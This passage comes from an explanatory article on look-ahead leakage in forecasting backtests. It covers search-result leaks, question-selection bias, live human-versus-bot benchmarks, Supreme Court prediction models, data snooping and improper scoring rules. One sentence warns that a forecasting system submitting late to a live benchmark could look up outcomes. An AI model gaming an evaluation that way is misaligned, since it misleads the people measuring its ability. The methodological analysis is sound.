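The drop from 0.24 to about 0.11 does not apply to backtests in general. The experiment used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, chosen because Google had returned at least one page that gave the answer away. It also gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas an ordinary backtest would mix them with dozens of harmless ones. If the same improvement applied to the 41% of questions for which Google returned such a page, and the scores on the rest stayed the same, the overall score would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19, which is still enough to make a mediocre forecaster look good.

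### Four ways past the filter

The most obvious leak comes from pages updated after the cutoff date. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google's date filter let through a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Material around an article can also leak later information. For the same question, the text of a 2016 article was clean, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

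Filtering by the page's own date does not solve the problem, because that date may be wrong. One page with a last-updated date of 2020 included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. For revised data, the solution in the earlier section was to look up the version that existed at the forecast time, but search engines do not offer that version of a page.

The fourth kind of leak comes from what a page omits. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter let through a CNN timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened. A program that searches pages for mentions of the outcome would find nothing to remove.

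Omissions could leak a court case's final duration in the same way. If a page that lists every Supreme Court decision up to day 150 omits the case, it reveals to a model forecasting as of day 30 that the case will still be pending on day 150.

A stricter check on each claim after the search can catch many leaks. Zhang and colleagues built a system that dates every claim in a draft rationale, searches again if any is too recent, and makes the final forecast from the approved claims only. On the older questions, this reduced the leaked share by 83% to 89%. The Brier score rose by 0.003 to 0.015, but this small loss of accuracy may not reflect worse forecasting, since some of the earlier accuracy came from leaks. On the newer questions, 3% to 4% of the influence still came from late claims.

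Removing contaminated pages can introduce its own bias. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that pointed towards the wrong outcome until its publisher corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version. If the researcher deletes the page because of the correction, the model forecasts without that evidence, and its forecast may look better than it would have been at the time.

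### The order of the results

Even if every page predates the cutoff, today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date became politically significant only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology near the top.

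They cannot prove that hindsight caused these rankings, but it is the natural explanation. In the court case, a search for the day-30 forecast might rank an obscure legal article first because on day 170 the Court relied on the article's argument. The article would be old enough to pass any date check, but its rank would still reveal something about the ruling.

A researcher can avoid this bias by ranking pages by a simple count of matching words or with a ranking model trained before the forecast time. Both are likely to find less useful pages than a modern search engine would, so the backtest may understate what a forecaster could have found.

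### Questions whose selection reveals the answer

The choice of questions can leak an outcome even when the training text and search results are clean. Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher included the question in a backtest in 2025. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. If every question in the test already has a known answer, a model can use that fact to deduce that the answer to this one is "no".

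The backtest has replaced one probability with another. The forecaster in 2021 needed

P( yes | information set in 2021 ),

but the selected questions reward an estimate of

P( yes | information set in 2021, and the question has resolved by 2025 ).

A cutoff on training or search doesn't remove the second condition, because it comes from how the researcher chooses questions. The Queen's hundredth birthday has now passed, so a backtest run today could use the question fairly.

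The previous section's questions about civil war in Sudan have the same flaw, but with the opposite answer. Even a few such questions could change which model ranks higher when scores are close, because a model that spots the pattern can get them right with almost no forecasting.

Questions that a program writes afterwards from news stories have a related problem, because news reports mostly cover things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have asked about beforehand. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way. Simple classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy by exploiting patterns in the wording.

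### Stored pages, saved searches and unresolved questions

Researchers have three main alternatives to a date filter, and they block different leaks:

| Method | Later facts on the pages | Hindsight in the ranking | Outcomes in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date filter on a live search engine | Often get through | Possible | Possible |
| Stored copies of dated pages | Blocked if the copies predate the forecast | Possible, depending on the search tool | Possible |
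| Saved results from each live run | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked for the original model, possible for a newer one |
| Questions not yet resolved | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Stored copies let researchers repeat a test as often as needed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) rebuilds the web as it was on a past date from dated captures of news sites and old revisions of Wikipedia articles. *FutureSim* (2026) replays the news day by day from December 24, 2025, so a model can revise its forecasts as the simulated days pass. It blocks web searches and limits the model to folders of articles from no later than the current simulated day.

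Chi and colleagues use stored articles to test models on the same questions at several dates. The accuracy of three models rose from about 62–65% early in a question's life to 77–80% one day before it resolved. With unrestricted web access after the outcomes were public, accuracy was 86–94%, which shows how much a model can gain by looking up the answer.

Their archive may contain more of the articles that turned out to matter than an ordinary search would have found, because a program collected some of the evidence after the outcomes were known. The program that checks dates cannot detect this, since each article really is old. Some other systems store the pages but rank them with today's Google, so the ranking bias remains.

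The most faithful record comes from saving every search and its results during a live forecast, as *FutureWorld* does for its daily training loop. If the court forecaster saves the results on days 30, 60 and 120, a later reader can see exactly what the model had on each day and in what order. The reader can also give the same results to a different model, provided its training text ends early enough. But that model might have searched for something else, and the record has no results for searches the first model never made. Saved results therefore work well for comparing how models weigh evidence, but not for comparing how they search.

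In a *prospective test*, forecasters record their forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the test needs no filter. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes a system that forecasts each question three times before its scheduled resolution, using only information public at the time. The main results cover 216 questions and count only the last forecast, made one day before resolution. Timing forecasts this way requires a scheduled resolution date, which Supreme Court decisions do not have.

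Even a prospective test prevents look-ahead leakage only for forecasts submitted by the deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes two live benchmarks, FutureX and ForecastBench, and warns that a system submitting late could find the outcomes by searching. FutureX results take about two weeks, but a test on Supreme Court cases would take months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

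### Where the live tests stand

The most informative prospective tests give language models and skilled people the same unresolved questions. Metaculus runs one called FutureEval. In its spring 2026 season, a new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. A team of the ten best automated forecasters, or bots, competed with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

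For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln( bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability ).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20.0, equivalent to the bots giving a 49% probability, and the professionals 60%, to an event that then happened. By spring 2026 the average had risen to −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season, equivalent to 59.8% against 60%. The professionals were still ahead, but the difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935).

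Only the best bots nearly tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking. In the spring season, Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so the questions used for the comparison did not affect the choice. But those results came from the same season, so a user in January could not have known which ten bots to trust.

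ForecastBench provides similar but less direct evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions.

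These results make it hard to dismiss language models' forecasting ability as a product of leaky backtests. They don't validate any particular backtest, because a system that forecasts well can still have an inflated score on old questions. FutureEval also gives each bot a single 90-minute window per question, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a bot would update a forecast on days 30, 60 and 120 of a case.

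## Which results count as out of sample, and how can leaks be found?

A result counts as out of sample only if the cases behind it were not used to fit or choose the model. Splitting the data by date keeps the test years out of the fitting, but an analyst who looks at those years and then changes the model has used them to choose it. The most direct way to find a leak is to change data from after a forecast's date and see whether the forecast changes. This check misses some leaks, which show up only when the analyst compares the backtest with live forecasts.

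### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | Error it rules out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | None of those below | The model may have memorised its own training cases |
| Random held-out cases | Memorising single cases, if all snapshots of a case stay together | Training on cases decided after the forecast time |
| Split by date | Training on later outcomes, if the analyst also removes cases that straddle the split | Final durations, revised values, hindsight in the choice of model |
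| Backtest on vintages | Revised or late values | Hindsight in the choice of model or of cases |
| Prospective test | Look-ahead leakage of every kind | Chance, and changes in the world after the test |

Random held-out sets are standard in machine learning, often as *k-fold cross-validation*. The analyst shuffles the cases into *k* groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. DSSG warns against this for data ordered in time, because the training set will probably include data from after the cases being predicted. With ten groups and court records from 1946 to 2015, the model that predicts a 1960 case is trained on about nine tenths of the decisions after 1960, including votes by justices who had not yet been appointed in 1960.

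Leakage sometimes inflates a score only slightly. In the study of how long lines of code survive, splitting by date gave only a little less concordance than a random split that kept whole commits together.

The ranking also assumes that the analyst does each test well. A random split of correct day-30 snapshots could give a more trustworthy figure than the split by term in the 2015 Supreme Court notebook, which gives the model each case's final delay. Even in a prospective test, running ten models live and reporting only the best uses hindsight, so the analyst must name the model before the outcomes arrive.

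### A ten-year memory chosen after two centuries

In the Supreme Court study, the baseline is partly in-sample even though the data are split by date. For each term, it finds the most common outcome of the previous *M* terms and predicts that outcome for every case. Because it uses only earlier outcomes, a check of dates would find no leak. But the researchers chose *M* = 10 after trying values on the whole record, and nobody in 1816 could have known that ten would be close to the best possible choice for predicting cases.

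Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this choice used "future information" and made the baseline harder for their model to beat. The model still outperformed the baseline by 2.7 percentage points on cases and 5.7 on votes. The baseline often won in the early decades, which they attribute partly to the future information.

Hindsight more often helps the researchers' own model, and some of it did here too. Katz and colleagues chose a random forest after it outperformed several other methods in their tests, including neural networks. They added the delay between argument and decision as an input because of a pattern in the three most recent terms, but the model used it for predictions from 1816 onwards. So the 2.7-point margin over the baseline could be too small or too large. The forest's settings probably matter little, since tuning them barely changed the accuracy.

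To build a baseline without hindsight, an analyst would choose *M* again before every term. For the 1900 term, the analyst would score every memory from 1 to 30 terms on the years before 1900 and use the best one, then do the same for 1901. The memory would vary, but a forecaster at the time could have achieved the resulting accuracy.

The first version of Katz and colleagues' model used only terms from 1946 on, because the older records had not been released. When those records came out, more than tripling the data, the researchers had an unusual chance to test the unchanged design on the one large set of cases that had not influenced it. Instead, they rebuilt the model on the longer record. That was a reasonable way to improve it, but it meant the earlier terms could no longer serve as an out-of-sample test.

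### Many backtests on the same period

Suppose an analyst tests 20 unrelated and worthless models on the same 100 cases, and each has a 50% chance of getting any case right. The best of the 20 will get about 59 right on average, even though its code contains no leak. On the next 100 cases, it will get about 50 right.

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, describe how this happens in economics. A researcher fits a model on the first part of a series, predicts the next value, adds that value to the training data and repeats this to the end of the series. Every prediction uses only earlier data, but the researcher then sees how well the model did and can try other predictors before publishing. Inoue and Kilian conclude that such out-of-sample tests are as vulnerable to this kind of search as in-sample tests are. The search doesn't have to be deliberate,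 because the same problem arises when several researchers try different predictors and only the significant results are published.

With 20 unrelated, worthless predictors and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each predictor at a threshold of about 0.25% would bring that chance back to about 5%. Inoue and Kilian use the same principle to work out stricter thresholds for their own tests. Any such correction requires knowing how many models people tried, which is a good reason to log every backtest, including the abandoned ones.

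The length of the training window is one of the easiest settings to search over without noticing. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that repeating tests with different windows can amount to data snooping, and they propose tests that cover a wide range of windows together. The ten-term memory is such a window, so charting the baseline's accuracy for every *M* would be more informative than giving the result for *M* = 10 alone.

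The simplest protection is to hold out the latest years and score the final model on them once. After that, those years are in-sample for the next version. Even five Supreme Court terms contain only about 375 cases, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. A test of that size could easily miss an improvement as large as the model's 2.7-point lead over the baseline.

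### The case for in-sample tests

Inoue and Kilian think economists give up data too readily. Many distrust a significant in-sample result until an out-of-sample test confirms it. Inoue and Kilian examine that habit for one particular question, which is whether a variable helps to predict an outcome at all. In their regression,

*yₜ* = *α*′*vₜ* + *β*′*wₜ* + *uₜ*,

*vₜ* stands for the inputs already in the model, *wₜ* for the candidate inputs and *uₜ* for the error. If *β* is zero, the candidate inputs don't improve the forecast.

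When *β* is zero and nobody has searched through alternatives, in-sample and out-of-sample tests both raise false alarms at their intended rate. Useless inputs improve the in-sample fit, but the standard F-test allows for that by raising its threshold as the number of inputs grows. When *β* is not zero, the in-sample test is often more likely to detect it, because it uses all the data. For example, a test with an 80% chance of finding a real effect in a full dataset has roughly a 51% chance in half of it. An input that "fails out of sample" may therefore be a real predictor that the researcher had too little data to confirm. In the published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005) add that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change plausibly explains why in-sample tests find predictability more often.

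This answers their question convincingly, but it does not show how accurate a forecast will be. Inoue and Kilian separate the two, noting that a model that is wrong in some respects can still forecast better. Their thresholds also depend on the number of coefficients in a linear regression, and a forest of deep trees has no equally simple count. A more powerful test does not help against look-ahead leakage either. If *wₜ* contains the final duration, the test is just more likely to give a significant result because of the leak.

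A researcher studying whether waiting time is related to unanimity should use every correctly built snapshot in one test. To find out how often the day-30 forecast is right, a lawyer needs cases that were not used to build the model.

### Scoring several forecasts of one case

A forecast that someone re-runs on days 30, 60 and 120 needs a separate score for each of those days. In the 100 imaginary cases from the section on elapsed time, a forecaster who knows only the share of unanimous decisions among pending cases would get these scores:

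| Forecast on | Cases pending | Forecast of a unanimous decision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 100 | 46% | 0.25 |
| Day 60, after that day's decisions | 70 | 31% | 0.22 |
| Day 120, after that day's decisions | 30 | 20% | 0.16 |

The score improves on later days, even though the forecaster can't tell pending cases apart, because most of the late cases end the same way. Each score therefore needs a baseline from the same day. A model that scores 0.20 on day 30 has reduced the baseline's error by 19%, while a model that scores 0.16 on day 120 does no better than its baseline.

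The forecasting site Metaculus already offers a "spot score", which counts only each forecaster's standing forecast at a specified time, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

Three forecasts for each of 100 cases are also not 300 independent results. If the Court surprises everyone, all three forecasts of that case are wrong together. For *n* cases with *m* forecasts each, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is roughly

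*n* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors within a case. With *ρ* at 0.8, the 300 forecasts contain about as much information as 115 independent ones. To get an honest margin of error, the analyst can draw 100 cases at random with replacement, keep all the forecasts of each case drawn, recalculate the score and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the scores then shows the uncertainty.

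Cases can also depend on each other, since those in one term share the same justices and sometimes the same legal question. Katz and colleagues report three tests of their case predictions. A test that treats every case as independent gives a *p*-value of around 10⁻¹⁹, meaning that a model with no advantage would almost never do so well. Two tests that use one accuracy figure per year give about 10⁻⁵ and 0.03. Dependence can't explain the whole gap, because the case-by-case test compares the model with a coin flip, while the yearly tests compare it with the ten-term baseline. The yearly tests are still the safer guide, and they give much weaker evidence that the model has an advantage.

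### When a question closes early

Averaging a question's daily scores can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 0.5 probability of happening on day 1 and cannot happen later. A question about it runs for ten days but closes immediately if the event happens. The forecaster reports *p* before the outcome of day 1 is known, and 0 on every later day.

If the site averages the Brier score over the days the question was open, a "yes" leaves one day with a score of (1 − *p*)². A "no" leaves ten days, of which only the first has an error, so the average is *p*²/10. The expected score is

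0.5 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.5 × *p*²/10,

which is lowest at *p* = 10/11, or 91%. That report has an expected score of 0.045, while the honest 50% has 0.138.

If the site always averages over all ten days and counts zero for the days after the event, the expected score becomes

0.5 × (1 − *p*)²/10 + 0.5 × *p*²/10,

and the best report is 50% again.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw on Good Judgment Open and other sites run on software from the company Cultivate Labs. In their terms, the scoring rule was not *proper*, because forecasters could expect a better score by reporting something they did not believe. In their main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. The best opening report is 74%. In general it is

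*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *k*),

where *q* is the true probability and *k* is the early period's share of the full duration. Sempere and Lawsen also consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and put the best report at 99.86%. That looks like an arithmetic slip, since the formula gives about 88%, but 88% is bad enough.

The flaw's effect on real forecasts is less clear. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early probabilities look too high. One question is not enough evidence to measure the effect, and they do not think the forecasters were deliberately gaming the score. Good Judgment told them it knew about the problem and had raised it during a US government forecasting tournament, where the other participants voted not to fix it. Good Judgment's in-house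 platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

Court cases have no scheduled closing date, but the same error appears if an analyst averages each case's score over the days it was pending and then averages across cases. In the 100-case example, the first 60 days make up all of a case's average if it was decided on day 60, half if it was decided on day 120 and 30% if it was decided on day 200. The best-scoring forecast of a unanimous decision for those 60 days is then 57%, although the correct forecast is 46%. The analyst can avoid this by fixing the period in advance, for example from argument to the end of June, and counting the score as zero for the days after the decision.

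Metaculus already works this way. Its *New scoring system* (2016) mentions a fix for early resolutions, and under the rules in place in August 2026, the site averages scores up to the scheduled closing date, with zeros after an early resolution. A forecaster who was right about an event that came early can therefore get a surprisingly small score. Metaculus calls this "score truncation", but Sempere and Lawsen call the same remedy *not* truncating the participation rate, so it is safer to check a site's formula than to rely on the label.

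One of the platforms they criticised, CSET-Foretell, later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed. Its archive still ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, and anyone using the ranking to find good forecasters should check how it handled questions that closed early.

### Late starters and skipped questions

Averaging someone's scores over only the days when they had a forecast also rewards waiting, because forecasting usually gets easier as information arrives. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each day without a forecast as if the person had given every possible outcome the same probability. They also propose giving later days more weight, on the grounds that errors are less excusable by then. They tested several such scores on 498 questions from a geopolitical tournament with 9,694 forecasters and found that the choice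 of score changes who appears to have the most foresight.

Their formula adds up the weighted daily scores and divides by the sum of the weights for all the days on which people could forecast the question. If those days end when the question resolves early, forecasters again have an incentive to exaggerate, and the extra weight on later days strengthens it. In the ten-day example, with weights rising linearly from 1 to 10, the best report on day 1 is 98%. Fixing the days and their weights in advance again removes the incentive.

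Whether late errors deserve more weight depends on who uses the forecast. A lawyer who must decide on day 30 whether to settle gains nothing from accuracy on day 120. Reporting scores separately by elapsed time lets each user see how accurate the forecast was on the day that matters to them.

Skipping hard questions can improve an average score too. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. A model that skips hard cases benefits in the same way, so a fair test requires a forecast for every pending case on every scheduled date.

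### Changing the future on purpose

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich present ways for modellers who had no control over data collection to detect leaks afterwards. DSSG would like "unit tests" for leakage, which are small automatic tests that programmers run whenever they change their code. It links to early work on a tool called *randomize_your_data*.

A useful unit test for a forecast made at time *t* has four steps:

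1. Run the whole procedure from the raw data, including the fitting, and save the inputs and the forecast.
2. Delete everything dated after *t* from a copy of the raw data and run it again.
3. Restore the later data, but replace them with absurd values, such as reversed outcomes and durations ten times too long, and run it a third time.
4. Compare the inputs and the forecasts from all three runs. They should be identical.

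This applies Fonseca's rule that two histories with the same past must produce the same forecast. Deleting records reveals code that only counts them, and altering records reveals code that reads their values. The analyst should compare the inputs as well as the forecasts, because a decision tree can give the same answer for a delay of 170 days as for one of 1,700. Random forests also need the same random seed in each run, or the forecasts will differ even without a leak.

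The automatic time-stamp check that Lê and colleagues built into their student forecasts is faster than the four-step test and can be run on every row, but both checks rely on the time stamps being correct. If an agency corrected a June 1 figure in July and the file still dates it June 1, the four-step test leaves the corrected value in place and all three runs agree. Both checks also miss hindsight in the choice of model and what a language model learned from its training text.

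### Comparing live inputs with recreated ones

A log of live inputs can reveal those silent corrections. On day 30, the forecaster saves every input the model received. Months later, the analyst uses the backtest's code to rebuild the day-30 inputs from the archive and compares the two sets value by value. A mismatch means that somebody revised the value, it arrived late, or the live code and the backtest code calculate it differently.

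Alfalah's study of electricity traders' weather data and the COVID-19 forecasts of McDonald and colleagues show how much such a comparison can reveal. McDonald and colleagues had an archive of old versions, but a forecaster without one can start logging today and make the same comparison within a few months.

The log covers only the period since it began, so even if every value for 2026 matches, the records from 1950 may still contain later corrections. The comparison also looks only at inputs, so it can't show whether the parameters were fitted using later outcomes.

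### Removing suspiciously strong inputs

The analyst can also refit the model leaving out one input at a time, or using only one input, and look for implausibly large changes in accuracy. Lê and colleagues, for example, got a suspiciously large jump in AUROC when they added later assessment records to their day-7 forecast.

DSSG notes that a stand-in for the outcome is often easy to spot because it makes the results perfect, but one that only approximates the outcome is harder to detect. A leak can also be spread across many columns, as it probably was in the 2008 pneumonia contest, where the winners' AUROC did not fall when they removed the variable they had built to exploit it. insideHPC's *Ask a Data Scientist* (2014) similarly warns that when one variable leaks, others usually do too, and that removing the obvious ones may make the hidden ones do more damage.

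An input that predicts the outcome strongly is not necessarily a leak, since some legitimate inputs are very informative. For each strong input, the analyst should find out who recorded it and when. If a leaking input has a legitimate version, replacing it is better than deleting it. For example, someone forecasting court cases would replace the final delay with the time elapsed so far.

### Comparing the backtest with live results

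If a backtest shows 70% accuracy and live forecasts reach 60%, the backtest is flawed, the world has changed, or the forecaster was unlucky. Over one Supreme Court term of 70 cases, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could score anywhere from about 59% to 81% by luck alone. Detecting a drop of five percentage points with reasonable confidence would take about 660 cases, or more than nine terms.

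The Court can also become harder to predict. Katz and colleagues report that their model beat the simple baselines for more than a century but did worse against two of them under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. That decline appears within the backtest, but someone who had started using the model live in 2005 might have blamed it on a leak.

The comparison becomes much more informative if the analyst later recreates the forecasts for the same live cases, using the same fitted models and the backtest's inputs. The drop then has two parts:

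backtest − live = (backtest − recreated) + (recreated − live).

Suppose the original backtest was right in 70% of cases, the recreated forecasts in 66% and the live ones in 60%. The six-point gap between the recreated and live forecasts must come from the inputs, because the cases and models are identical. Comparing the logged inputs with the recreated ones will show which values differed. The four-point gap between the backtest and the recreated forecasts could come from hindsight in the choice of model, a change in the Court or chance, and one term has too few decisions to tell these apart.
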